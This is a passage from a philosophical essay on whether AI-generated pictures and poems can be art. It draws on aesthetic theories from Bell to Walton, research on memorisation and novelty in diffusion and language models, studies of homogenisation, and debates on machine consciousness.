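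So Levinson's definition still divides generated pictures, though not where Leo divides them. If a program produced and posted a thousand winter trees overnight, and nobody chose or intended any of them, none would be art, even if one looked exactly like A. That picture could become art if someone later found it and exhibited it. The version Levinson published in 1979 may complicate this, because it requires the person to have a proprietary right over the object. He didn't think an artist could turn other people's property into art just by intending it, and it isn't always clear who owns a generated picture.

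The definition explains each artwork by earlier ones, so it can't explain the first. It also has trouble with art from a tradition that has no historical connection to ours. These are problems for the definition of human art, but they matter little for B, whose maker lives among paintings and photographs.

### The experience on offer

The purest experience-based theory is formalism. In *Art* (1914) the English critic Clive Bell argued that something is art because it has significant form, a combination of lines and colours that stirs a particular aesthetic emotion. Pictures A and B have the same lines and colours, so on this theory either both are art or neither is. Of the theories here, formalism contradicts Leo's claim most directly. It also implies that frost on a window can be art, since frost can have lovely lines. Excluding the frost requires a criterion other than form, and most later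 writers use intention.

Under Monroe Beardsley's 1982 definition, an artwork is either an arrangement that someone intended to be "capable of affording an experience with marked aesthetic character", or an arrangement of a type that people typically intend to have that capacity. Frost meets neither condition. Picture B may well meet the first, because its maker presumably wanted something pleasant to look at, and the developers of some image models train them on records of which pictures people like. Even if nobody had that intention for B, it meets the second, since people typically intend landscape pictures to be rewarding to look at.

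Nick Zangwill requires more. On his definition, a thing is art only if someone had the insight that certain ordinary properties, such as an arrangement of colours, would give it certain aesthetic properties, such as delicacy, and because of that insight intentionally gave it those aesthetic properties as envisaged. The painter of A could have foreseen that a thin line of grey would make the tree look frail. The maker of B had no particular line in mind. C is a mixed case, because the artist sometimes reworked a result to get an effect she had foreseen and sometimes kept an accidental effect she liked. Although Zangwill's theory is aesthetic, it excludes B for much the same reason as the Thomist account does.

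Aesthetic theories have trouble accounting for *Fountain*. Beardsley denied that readymades are art, so his theory seems to admit picture B and exclude the urinal, while Misselhorn's does the reverse. The philosopher Alice Helliwell has said it is hard to see why a urinal could be art and the work of a generative algorithm could not. Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, replies that the two are not comparable. She argues that *Fountain* matters because it is mundane, while generated pictures attract attention because people enjoy looking at them. She is right that *Fountain*'s success doesn't show that a pretty picture is art, but it does show that art doesn't require human handwork, which is probably all Helliwell's argument needs.

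*The antinomy of artificial art* (Moore, 2025) presents three claims that each seem plausible but conflict with one another: generated images can be artworks, every artwork has an artist, and generated images have no clear artist. Levinson would reject the third claim for any picture that someone seriously intends for regard. Beardsley could reject the claim that every artwork has an artist, since the second part of his definition allows an arrangement of the right type to be art even if no one had an aesthetic purpose for that particular arrangement.

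Ted Nannicelli gives up the first claim, at least for what he calls mass AI-art, meaning images that people without special skill make by entering a prompt. Picture B is a clear example. According to Vlaad, Nannicelli thinks we enjoy such images as we enjoy nature, for their appearance alone, because they lack the kind of history that informs our response to a painting. He also compares their makers to people who took Polaroid snapshots to keep a memory, not to make art.

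Vlaad answers that the prompt is part of an image's history and can change how we see it. One example is a joke image titled *9/11 gender reveal*, which looks merely shocking until the title suggests a satire on extravagant parties. Andy Warhol exhibited Polaroids, and companies sell image generators as a way for everyone to make art. Vlaad concludes that most mass AI-art is art, but bad art. That seems fair for much of it, but the reply about prompts is weak for picture B, because learning that someone typed "a cherry tree in winter" tells a viewer almost nothing that the picture didn't already show.

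### How origin can change what there is to see

Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) is the main challenge to the assumption, made so far, that A and B could differ ontologically and still be aesthetically the same. Walton argues that a work's aesthetic properties, such as being serene or violent, depend on the category in which it is correct to perceive it, and that facts about its origin help determine which category is correct.

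A feature is standard for a category if it helps place a work in that category, as flatness does for paintings. It is variable if it makes no difference to whether a work belongs, like the particular colours in a painting, and contra-standard if it tends to disqualify the work, like an object sticking out of the canvas. We mostly take standard features for granted and respond to the variable ones. In Walton's imagined society of guernica-makers, the shapes and colours of Picasso's *Guernica* are standard and its flatness is variable, so people there notice the flatness and find the picture lifeless.

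Someone might conclude that the picture is violent for us and lifeless for them, and that nobody is wrong. Walton refuses to, because too much of what people say about art assumes that a judgement can be mistaken. He gives four considerations that count towards a category being the correct one:

1. The work has a large number of features that are standard for the category.
2. The work is better when people perceive it in that category.
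3. The artist intended or expected people to perceive it in that category.
4. The society in which the artist made it recognised the category.

Pictures A and B look exactly alike and come from the same society, so the first, second and fourth considerations can't distinguish them. The third can, if their makers had different expectations. Walton also gave some weight to how a work is made. He thought that if a print was etched, it is probably correct to see it as an apparent etching, and not as an apparent woodcut or drawing. He wrote "apparent" because he wanted categories that viewers can recognise by looking. By the same reasoning, it is probably correct to see B as a generated image, even though nothing in it shows its origin.

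Suppose both pictures show every twig in fine detail. In paintings the amount of detail is variable, and a painter who puts in every twig has chosen to, so picture A can look patient and even obsessive. Image models produce fine detail as easily as coarse, so someone who has looked at thousands of generated images would find it close to standard and hardly notice the twigs in picture B. That viewer might notice instead how conventionally the tree is centered. If Walton is right, A really is patient, and anyone who finds B patient is mistaken.

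Fifty years later Walton, in *Aesthetic Properties*, confirmed that how a work was made can affect how it is correct to perceive it, whether or not anyone can perceive in the work how it was made. He also uses this to explain why a forgery can differ aesthetically from an original, since we don't normally see a picture as forged. He doubts, though, that hearing music as composed by Brahms differs from hearing it as Brahmsian, and he mentions that computer-generated Brahmsian music might fool a listener. So on his account, learning that a model made picture B changes which of B's visible features ought to stand out, but doesn't add a visible quality of being machine-made.

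This fits Leo's word "before", since the aesthetic difference follows from a fact about origin. But it means that one can't concede that A and B are aesthetically equal and then argue only about what they are. They could be equal only in the sense that an uninformed viewer would have the same experience of each. Walton's difference is much more ordinary than the one Leo has in mind. An etching and an identical-looking pen drawing would differ in the same way, and nobody thinks they belong to different orders of being. Generated images might just be one more category beside etchings and watercolours.

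Zangwill resists Walton's conclusion. He suggests that "lifeless" and "violent" work like "tall": a person can be tall for one group and short for another while their height stays the same. On this view, Picasso's canvas is lively for a painting and dull for a guernica, but its degree of liveliness is fixed. Savčić finds this implausible, because it would make the dullest guernica livelier than any painting. Zangwill concedes that when a picture represents something, its aesthetic properties can depend partly on its history. A and B are both pictures of a tree, so he can allow them to differ. The disagreement is therefore about abstract pictures, where Zangwill would judge a painter's grid and a model's identical grid to be aesthetically the same.

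Daniel Nathan objected in 1973 that a critic can find the right category by examining the work, without asking what the artist intended. If that is so, A and B belong in the same category. Walton replied that absurd categories can also fit a work well. His example was a Stravinsky song, which fits the category of works whose first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic intervals are major seconds and which meet two other equally arbitrary conditions. Something besides fit therefore has to narrow the choice, but the categories a society recognises could do much of that without the maker's intention. Walton's case for separating A from B is therefore strongest where it relies on the process of production.

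Savčić applies the four considerations to AICAN, a system that Ahmed Elgammal's laboratory at Rutgers University trained on more than 80,000 works of Western art. During training, one signal rewarded it for producing images that resembled art, and another penalised it for reproducing a recognised style. She argues that its images meet the first two considerations and fail the others, because the system has no intentions and its training steers it away from established categories. In her example, a Mondrian composition looks sparse to a newcomer and dense to someone who knows his work, and the second viewer is right. If AICAN had produced the same image, neither viewer would be right, just as no one is right about the mood of a cloud. She concludes that AICAN's images are aesthetic objects but not artworks.

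Her argument is stronger for AICAN than for picture B, since winter landscapes are a long-established category and B's maker presumably expected people to see one. The last step of her argument also has a gap. Walton thought there was probably no answer to whether Giacometti's thin metal figures should be seen simply as sculptures, which makes them look emaciated, or as thin metal sculptures, which draws attention to the position of their limbs. Nobody concludes from this that the figures aren't art, so uncertainty about the correct category shouldn't by itself disqualify a generated image either.

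Walton's argument needs some adjustment for writing, because people don't perceive a poem's qualities as they perceive colours. He accepts that readers can still experience a text in a category. The philosopher Stacie Friend gives the example of the scene in *Gulliver's Travels* where courtiers compete for office by dancing on a rope. It is a strange custom if one reads the book as fantasy and a savage joke if one reads it as satire. The widower's four lines about winter might be restrained if he has much more to say and holds it back, while the same words from a language model may only be plain. So even a reader who agrees with Goodman that there is only one poem here has to decide how to read it, and its origin seems relevant to that.

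### When institutions cite their own verdict

Institutional theories give no guidance to a museum or prize jury that has to decide about generated work. Suppose a jury refuses a picture because it isn't art. If something is art because bodies like the jury accept it, the jury has said only that it refuses the picture because it hasn't accepted it. If the jury has some other reason, for example that the picture has no author, then that reason determines whether the picture is art, and somebody who had never heard of the jury could use it just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar dilemma for historical definitions that rely on experts, and compares it to the one in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

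Graham McFee has replied that experts' judgment can be enough to make something art and still rest on reasons, because accepting a new category of art makes available reasons that nobody could have given before. This is plausible for the acceptance of readymades, which gave critics a way of discussing choice and context. It is less helpful for a refusal, because the jury that turns B away has not created a category in which B could fail.

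In 1917 the directors of the Society of Independent Artists refused to show Duchamp's urinal, *Fountain*, although the Society had promised to show the work of anyone who paid its fee. Almost everyone now thinks they were wrong about whether it was art. An institutional theorist can say that Duchamp had already conferred that status by submitting it, but then the directors' refusal had no effect on what it was. Under Dickie's 1974 definition, one person acting for the artworld can make something a candidate for appreciation, and no number of later refusals can undo that. If a gallery had already exhibited picture B, a jury could withhold its prize but could not make the picture stop being art.

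Institutions may also be wrong about facts that don't depend on them. Adajian (2018), in *Notes to The Definition of Art*, gives the example of a recession, which can happen even if nobody regards anything as a recession. If art is like a recession in this way, there can be artworks that no institution recognises, and presumably things in museums that aren't art.

Catharine Abell's institutional theory comes closer to giving a museum grounds for its decisions. She identifies art institutions by the functions people value them for, such as promoting the expression of emotion or posing intellectual challenges. For her, an artwork is a product of such an institution that directly affects how well the institution performs those functions. A museum could refuse picture B because it expresses nobody's emotion and poses no challenge, and others could dispute this by pointing to the picture. The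 museum would have to apply the same test to dull handmade landscapes, and picture C might do better than many of them.

An institution can also reject generated work without making any claim about what art is. A poetry prize for writers under twenty-five excludes older poets without implying that their work isn't poetry.

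## Whether learning from other people's works makes machine output derivative in kind

Leo XIV's October phrase, "statistical calculation based on millions of images created by others", is true of image models, but people who object to such calculation may mean any of three things. Some mean that the model copies, so its pictures belong to somebody else. Some mean that it produces nothing new, even when it copies nobody. Others mean that companies used artists' work without asking. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a model trained only on licensed pictures could still copy them, and one trained on pictures used without permission could still produce something original.

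Leo's choice of words also varies. In January he warned against settling for "an artificial statistical compilation", according to USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says*. A compilation collects existing pieces, while a calculation can produce a result that was not among its inputs. Which word better fits an image model is partly a factual question.

### What a model keeps from its training pictures

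The image model Stable Diffusion has 890 million adjustable numbers, and its developers trained it on 160 million pictures, according to *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). That is between five and six numbers per picture, while each picture, at 512 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, contains 786,432. The model therefore can't hold copies of more than a tiny fraction of its training pictures. Each picture slightly changes the same shared numbers during training, and the model mostly retains what many pictures have in common.

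Individual pictures still leave traces in a model. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models remove noise more accurately from their training pictures than from other pictures. The gap widens as training continues, whether or not the model outputs copies.

### Why a perfect model could only copy

Suppose the network became perfect at working out which training picture lies beneath the noise. Given a noisy mixture, its best guess would be an average of all the training pictures, each weighted by the probability that the mixture came from it.

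A training collection might contain only two pictures, each a single point, one black (0) and one white (1). Partway through generation, when the point is an equal mixture of picture and noise, its value might be 0.35. A perfect network then gives white a probability of 55 per cent. That guess moves the value slightly towards white, which raises the probability of white at the next step and moves the value further. By the time the share of noise has fallen to 0.15, the probability of white is over 99.9 per cent, so the result will be white, not grey. With millions of pictures, a perfect network likewise leads the process to settle on one of them and reproduce it.

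An image model that fully achieved its training objective would only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) conclude in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that any originality must come from the network's failure to achieve that objective. The usefulness of this failure needs explaining, since most ways of failing would produce incoherent images.

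### Recombining patches

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, an older design with two built-in limits. Such a network decides how to change each point by looking only at a small window around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best that any network could do under those limits. The answer is the same weighted average as before, with patches in place of whole pictures:

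clean value of a point = the sum, over all training patches, of (the patch's centre point × the probability that the noisy window came from that patch)

The formula now estimates distant parts of the picture separately. One part can match a patch from one training picture while another matches a patch from a different one, and the patches can end up in places where they never were. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect network could produce only those two. With windows three points wide, the formula can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each point has the majority colour of its own window, and there are an enormous number of these.

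The researchers then gave the formula and some trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. The networks had trained on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. The median r², where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the collection. The formula needs no training, only a measurement of how large the windows are at each stage. It also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. These occur because the windows are less than about five pixels wide late in the process, so each part of the picture is generated without information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

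This is strong evidence about small convolutional networks, but it applies less well to current systems. Most of those use attention, a mechanism that relates every part of a picture to every other part. For a network with attention, the median match with the patch-recombining formula fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only copies whole pictures. The network often made a recognisable object where the patch-recombining formula produced a jumble of parts. Recombining patches is therefore part of what such a network does, and Kamb and Ganguli leave the rest to future work.

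*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which reads machine learning through the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, concludes from this research that a diffusion model's novelty is calculation over a stock of image fragments, not "authentic bringing-forth (poiesis)". This is close to Leo's claim, but it also proposes a mechanism.

But people also make art out of fragments. In the fourth century the Roman poet Ausonius composed a wedding poem entirely from lines and half-lines of Virgil, a form called a cento. His fragments were much easier to recognise than a patch five pixels wide, but the patches in a generated picture can be larger. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026), which applies similar mathematics to restoring damaged pictures, finds that large connected areas can come from a single training picture when there is little noise. If Ausonius made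 a poem and the model did not make a picture in the same sense, the reason must be that he chose each line to say something about a wedding. That is the intentionalist's reason, and it would hold even if the model recombined nothing.

### When a model starts to copy

Built-in limits are only one explanation for why models don't simply reproduce their data. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, give more weight to when training stops. They trained networks on between 2,048 and 16,384 small pictures. Each network went through a period of producing new pictures and began to copy only if training continued long enough. The time before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of pictures. If that rule holds at larger scales, copying would take nearly 80,000 times longer to begin with 160 million pictures than with 2,048,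 and developers stop long before then. Larger networks began to copy sooner but also made better pictures beforehand. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the same progression from new work to copies in diffusion models for both text and images.

Marion and Wu think this largely explains why big models don't copy everything. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) disagrees, saying it is still unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise. Part of the disagreement is over what "generalise" should mean. Marion and Wu separate novelty, the absence of copying, from fidelity, how closely the results resemble the kind of picture the model is supposed to make. Pure noise would count as novel, and photocopies of the training pictures would count as faithful. They also found that the usual quality scores were almost the same whether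 they compared the output with training pictures or with unseen ones, even after a network had started copying, so an excellent score doesn't show that a model is original.

### How many pictures models reproduce

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" describes the best-known early attempt to count copies. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected copying and compared the result with the training pictures. They confirmed 94 copies by a strict measure of distance between images, and 109 when they also judged by eye. The 109 are about one in 3,200 of the pictures tested, which were chosen as the most likely to be copied. Imagen, a larger Google model that had trained for longer on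 fewer pictures, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 they tested. Small models trained on tens of thousands of pictures reproduced 2.5 per cent of their training data.

These counts depend on how thoroughly people search and on what they count. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) added noise to a picture and had the same version of Stable Diffusion remove it, for thousands of rounds. Without any prompt, the model settled on certain scenes. One was a room with a yellow chair, apparently a template that online shops use to display different wall art. Ordinary use rarely produces such scenes, so counts based on it miss some of what a model has stored.

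A careless test overcounts memorised pictures. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) compares the pictures a model makes for suspect captions with those it makes for control captions. By this test, 35 of 61 candidate pictures for a slightly later version of Stable Diffusion count as memorised, against 49 by a looser one. Few of the 35 are pixel-for-pixel copies. A model that others developed from Stable Diffusion had memorised mostly the same pictures. The artist of picture C, who trained an existing model further, may therefore have inherited copies she knew nothing about.

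Repetition in the training data is a major cause of exact copying, and developers can reduce it. According to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), exact copying is much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates before training. Picture B shows an ordinary subject, a bare cherry tree in winter, and is very unlikely to be a copy of any one photograph unless that photograph appeared many times online.

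### How much of a book a model can repeat

Language models copy more than image models do, but very unevenly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Sliding a window through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least one in a thousand. This is a high probability for an exact 50-token match, since even a model that was 90 per cent sure of every token would reach only about one in 200. In books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the test.

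Most models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of passages on average across the collection, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. For 43 per cent of the *Harry Potter* text, it had at least an even chance of continuing word for word, and when given only the first few words, it wrote out almost the whole book. It had memorised less than 0.5 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey.

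In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether commercial chatbots would reproduce copyrighted books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). On a plain request, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent. Most of their attempts with eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less of the text.

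Another 2026 study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported higher figures, with models able to reproduce 85 to 90 per cent of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that it counted matches of only five words, such as "two cups on the table", and pooled them from about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. Researchers normally require about 37 consecutive words before they rule out coincidence. Cooper's objection seems right, but the usual standard is hard to apply to short poems. The widower's four lines about winter probably have fewer than 37 words, so if a model produced the same lines, nobody could tell from their length alone whether it had memorised them or arrived at them independently.

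### What copying would make the output

If picture B turned out to be a near copy of a photograph in the training data, it would be a reproduction of that photograph, as a postcard of the *Mona Lisa* is a reproduction of the painting. It would then be a different kind of thing from what everyone had assumed. Of the three complaints, this one is ontological when true, because it concerns which work the picture is an instance of.

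The complaint about copying doesn't support Leo's conclusion, though. A memorised *Harry Potter* is still a human's book, and on Goodman's view the model's text is as much an instance of it as any printed copy. So copying brings a model's output closer to human art. The complaint also applies to only some outputs, and people make copies too. In 1976 an American judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied an older song in "My Sweet Lord". Anyone who claims a difference between all machine output and all human art has to look at the pictures that are not copies.

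### What kind of novelty a model shows

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as a collage or a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style, such as a new sonnet or a fugue on a new theme. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style, so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. Boden's examples include Schoenberg, who gave up the home key that had organised Western music for centuries.

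Patch mosaics are plainly combinational, but a model doesn't automatically gain even this ability from its data. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) describes two models trained on pictures that each contained a single object. The model with a standard design generated one object regardless of its instructions. The other could generate up to five because it was restricted to processing small areas of the image.

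Image models also seem capable of exploration, since they can produce any number of winter landscapes that nobody has painted. Transformation is harder to find. Each step of generation moves a picture towards what the training data makes probable, whereas an artist who changes the rules does something that existing work makes improbable. Developers can push against this, as Elgammal's laboratory did when it penalised AICAN for reproducing recognised styles. But random noise also departs from every known style. When Schoenberg abandoned the home key, he also worked out how to go on composing without one, and other composers could then work in the same way.

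Even if models never transform a style, their output would not necessarily differ in kind from human art, because very few artists have transformed a style either. Icon painters have followed inherited patterns for centuries and regard it as a virtue. Picture A shows a bare tree in winter, one of the most familiar subjects in painting. Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and A's painter probably had only the first sort. A test of historical novelty would therefore put A and B in the same class. Lack of novelty could show at most that much machine output is minor work, which is a judgment of worth rather than kind.

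### New results in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. The systems could not have copied these proofs, because none existed, so a system that learns from existing work can produce new work. Most of the results seem to be exploratory in Boden's sense, because a proof follows accepted rules, but their novelty is not trivial, since specialists had failed to prove them for decades.

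One reason this doesn't carry over easily to art is how the systems are trained. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a system can try many arguments and learn from the ones that work, including arguments unlike any that people have written. Nothing can check a poem or a picture in that way. Reward models for pictures learn from people's past preferences, so they steer an image model towards existing taste. This may be a large part of why the same companies' systems are more surprising in mathematics than in verse.

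The other reason is that a correct proof is equally correct whoever finds it, and mathematicians can use it without knowing its author. If artworks were like proofs, B would be as good a picture as A and the dispute would be settled. Leo, Davies and Michaels all deny, for different reasons, that artworks are like proofs. The mathematical results show that machines can make something new, but they are not evidence about whether a poem needs somebody to mean it.

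### Whether the results are becoming more alike

In the October address Leo XIV named "homogenization" as one of the great dangers of the age, alongside censorship. Researchers have tested parts of this claim. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask a language model for one idea or for up to five. Readers who didn't know which writers had help found the stories with AI ideas more creative and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more like one another than the stories people wrote alone.

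Later work has found similar patterns when models work alone. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. In another 2025 experiment, Arend Hintze and colleagues had one program draw a picture, another describe it, and the first draw the description, over and over. They ran the loop 700 times from varied starting prompts, and the pictures converged on about a dozen stock subjects, including stormy lighthouses and grand interiors.

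People don't use image models in quite that way, and those who select and edit do better. Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee studied more than four million works on an art-sharing site in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024). After artists adopted image generators, the average novelty of their subjects fell, but the novelty of their most unusual subjects rose. That fits the difference between B and C, since a user who keeps the first result gets a typical one.

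These results also fit what Kamb and Ganguli found, although they may seem to conflict. A patch mosaic could take an enormous number of forms, but developers tune their systems to favour the most likely and popular ones. The resulting sameness is a property of a whole collection of works. It is a reason to worry about what people will see and read, but it can't make a single picture a different kind of thing. If B were the only generated picture in the world, there would be no others for it to resemble, and Leo would presumably still say that it was not art.

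### How people learn from other people's work

Defenders of AI often reply that human artists also learn from other people's work. Apprentices copied their masters' drawings for centuries. In 1889 and 1890 Vincent van Gogh painted about twenty pictures after Jean-François Millet, working from black-and-white prints and supplying the colour himself. He compared this to a musician playing Beethoven. People also absorb styles without noticing, and they quote other works, as T. S. Eliot did when he put a line of Edmund Spenser's into *The Waste Land* and named the source in his notes.

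Artists and models use other people's works in different ways. Eliot wanted readers to recognise his borrowing from Spenser, whereas nobody is making an allusion when a model repeats a memorised line. Van Gogh chose to learn from Millet because he admired him, while an image model learns from whatever pictures its developers supply. Van Gogh had also seen peasants and fields, but a model trained only on pictures can draw only on what people have already photographed or made by hand.

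The last difference is the closest to Leo's phrase "created by others", but two cases count against relying on it. In 1515 Albrecht Dürer made a woodcut of a rhinoceros, an animal he had never seen, from a description and someone else's sketch. He gave it armour-like plates and an extra horn on its back, a mistake like a model's third trouser leg. No one thinks the woodcut is less a work of art because he relied on others for the animal's appearance. An image model could also be trained entirely on photographs from automatic street cameras, which no person created in the sense Leo had in mind. If dependence on other artists were what set machine output apart, this model's cherry tree would be closer to art than picture B. Leo would surely reject that, as would most people who agree with him, because they think the model lacks understanding, whatever pictures it learned from.

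### Use without permission

Many artists who object to image models care less about novelty than about consent. Companies collected their pictures without asking or paying, and now sell a service that competes with the artists. Leo touched on this too in his January message, when he warned about what might become of the "masterpieces of human genius" in music, art and literature if people let AI take over production.

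This complaint may be the most serious of the three, but it concerns permission, not what kind of thing the output is. If a company bought licences for its whole collection and trained the same network on the same pictures in the same order, it would get the same cherry tree. Similarly, a museum may have to return a painting that it learns was looted, but the object is still a painting. The singers' consent to the recordings that Herndon and Dryhurst used in *The Call* made the project fairer, but it did not give the model a capacity that others lack.

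Courts may decide that some unlicensed training is unlawful. The output would then have a legal history, much as a banknote has one because a central bank issued it. Even then, different people would be to blame in different cases. The person who typed the prompt for picture B had no say in what the company collected. The artist of picture C chose the additional pictures herself, and if other people had made them, she could have asked their permission.

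## Whether a machine could come to have what it is said to lack

If learning from other people's work does not make a model's output a different kind of thing, the difference has to come from something the model lacks. The candidates so far are a body, mortality, understanding, experience, intention and responsibility. Leo did not limit his claim about what a machine "can" generate to current machines, but engineers might be able to supply some of the six. If picture B fails to be art only because nobody has yet built a model with intentions, a later model could make an identical picture that is art. B itself would still not be art, because later engineering cannot change how it was made.

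| What the model lacks | Is it missing today? | Would it always be missing? |
|---|---|---|
| A body | Yes, from image and language models, but not from robots | No |
| Mortality | Yes, if it means having a life to lose | Depends on experience |
| Understanding | Partly, since models can explain and apply a great deal | Unknown for things like grief |
| Experience | Probably, but nobody has established it | The main views disagree |
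| Intention | Disputed, since some systems now pursue goals | Probably not, in the weaker senses |
| Responsibility | Yes | Depends on intention and on what people will hold to account |

Engineers can already give a model a body by installing it in a robot. They could also give it a limited life by keeping the program on one computer, preventing copies and letting the computer wear out. But wearing out would not by itself give the machine anything to express, just as it gives a car nothing to express. Spadaro's point that machines do not die matters because people care about dying. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers don't "give a damn", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on creativity applies the phrase to programs that make art. Caring seems to require experience, so a body and a limited life would help only a machine that already had experiences.

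Understanding is harder to classify. A system that proves a theorem nobody could prove before must understand some mathematics, in the sense that it can use and explain it. John Searle argued in 1980 that this is not enough for real understanding. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers are good, but the man understands none of them. Critics reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, that would not answer Leo's complaint in paragraph 99 that machines do not know love "from within", because that complaint is again about experience.

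Whether something is responsible depends partly on whether other people hold it responsible. The law holds companies responsible. A company has no feelings, but its owners lose money when it pays a fine. A model currently has nothing comparable to lose.

### Three views of experience

Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a wish because of what causes it and what it causes in turn. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) describes the computational version, on which the right computations produce consciousness whatever they run on. David Chalmers argues for a similar view with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace a painter's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. At every stage, she says that the cherry tree she is painting looks the same to her. It would be strange if her experience had been fading while she sincerely said otherwise.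 If it did not fade, a machine can have experience.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation alone is probably not enough. In his account, the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and correcting things like its temperature and blood sugar, and emotions are how this regulation feels to the animal. Someone who agrees with him could reply to Chalmers that no chip could fully replace a neuron, because a neuron also feeds and repairs itself.

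Searle remarked that nobody gets wet from a computer simulation of a storm. A simulated addition, however, gives the real sum. Functionalists think experience is like the addition, Seth thinks it is more like the storm, and no experiment so far can show which is right.

Like Leo, Seth ties inner life to a vulnerable body, but he does not treat the gap between humans and machines as permanent. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine might have them without being alive.

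In the Catholic view, by contrast, the lack follows from what a machine is. The human intellect is a power of a spiritual soul, which God creates directly. Aquinas held that the soul makes a living thing a single being, whereas an artifact is only an arrangement of materials. On this view, improving a model does not bring it closer to having a soul.

Alan Turing anticipated the objection that machines lack souls in 1950. He answered that it limits God's power, since God could presumably give a machine a soul, and that engineers would then be doing no more than parents do when they have a child. A follower of Aquinas can reply that a child's body is a living whole, fit to have a soul, and a machine is not. On this view, machines will always lack souls unless someone builds one that is alive, a possibility Seth also takes seriously. The disagreement is then over whether people could ever build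 such a machine.

### Testing for experience

Asking a language model about its feelings tells us little, because it learned from people who wrote about theirs. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues instead examined how AI systems work. From five scientific theories of consciousness they derived 14 indicators, features that a conscious system should have if one of the theories is true. One theory requires a workspace with limited capacity whose contents are available to the rest of the system. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts, they concluded that no current system was conscious but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

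*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses numerical probabilities in a similar exercise. It gives each system a one-in-six starting probability of being conscious, then calculates how the evidence should change that figure under each of a range of stances on what consciousness is. It found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and was much stronger against simpler systems. For ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts, the highest probability under any stance was 0.03.

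Lowering the probability that ELIZA is conscious from one in six to 0.03 requires evidence that is between six and seven times as likely if ELIZA is not conscious as if it is. The same evidence would lower a probability of one in two to about 0.13. The numbers are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how likely any one of them is to be conscious.

Both methods also depend on theories of consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that the theories are very different and sometimes imply contradictory markers, and that biological views would rule out current systems altogether. In an interview with Thought Economics, the philosopher Tom McClelland defends agnosticism about whether AI could be conscious. So Leo is probably right that today's models feel nothing, and the case seems stronger still for the image generator behind picture B, which runs for a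 few seconds and keeps no memory of it. But the evidence is uncertain, and the next generation of systems will need a new judgement.

### Whether creativity needs an agent

A person walking through a studio knocks over some paint, which lands on a canvas and happens to make a beautiful and original picture. The philosopher Berys Gaut says that this person was lucky, not creative. Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, build a general argument on cases like this:

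1. A creative thing must be new and valuable, but the spilled paint shows that this is not enough. It must also come about in the right way.
2. To call something creative is to praise someone for it.
3. Praise is appropriate only for those who are responsible for what they do.
4. So the right way must involve an agent, who produces the thing other than by accident.

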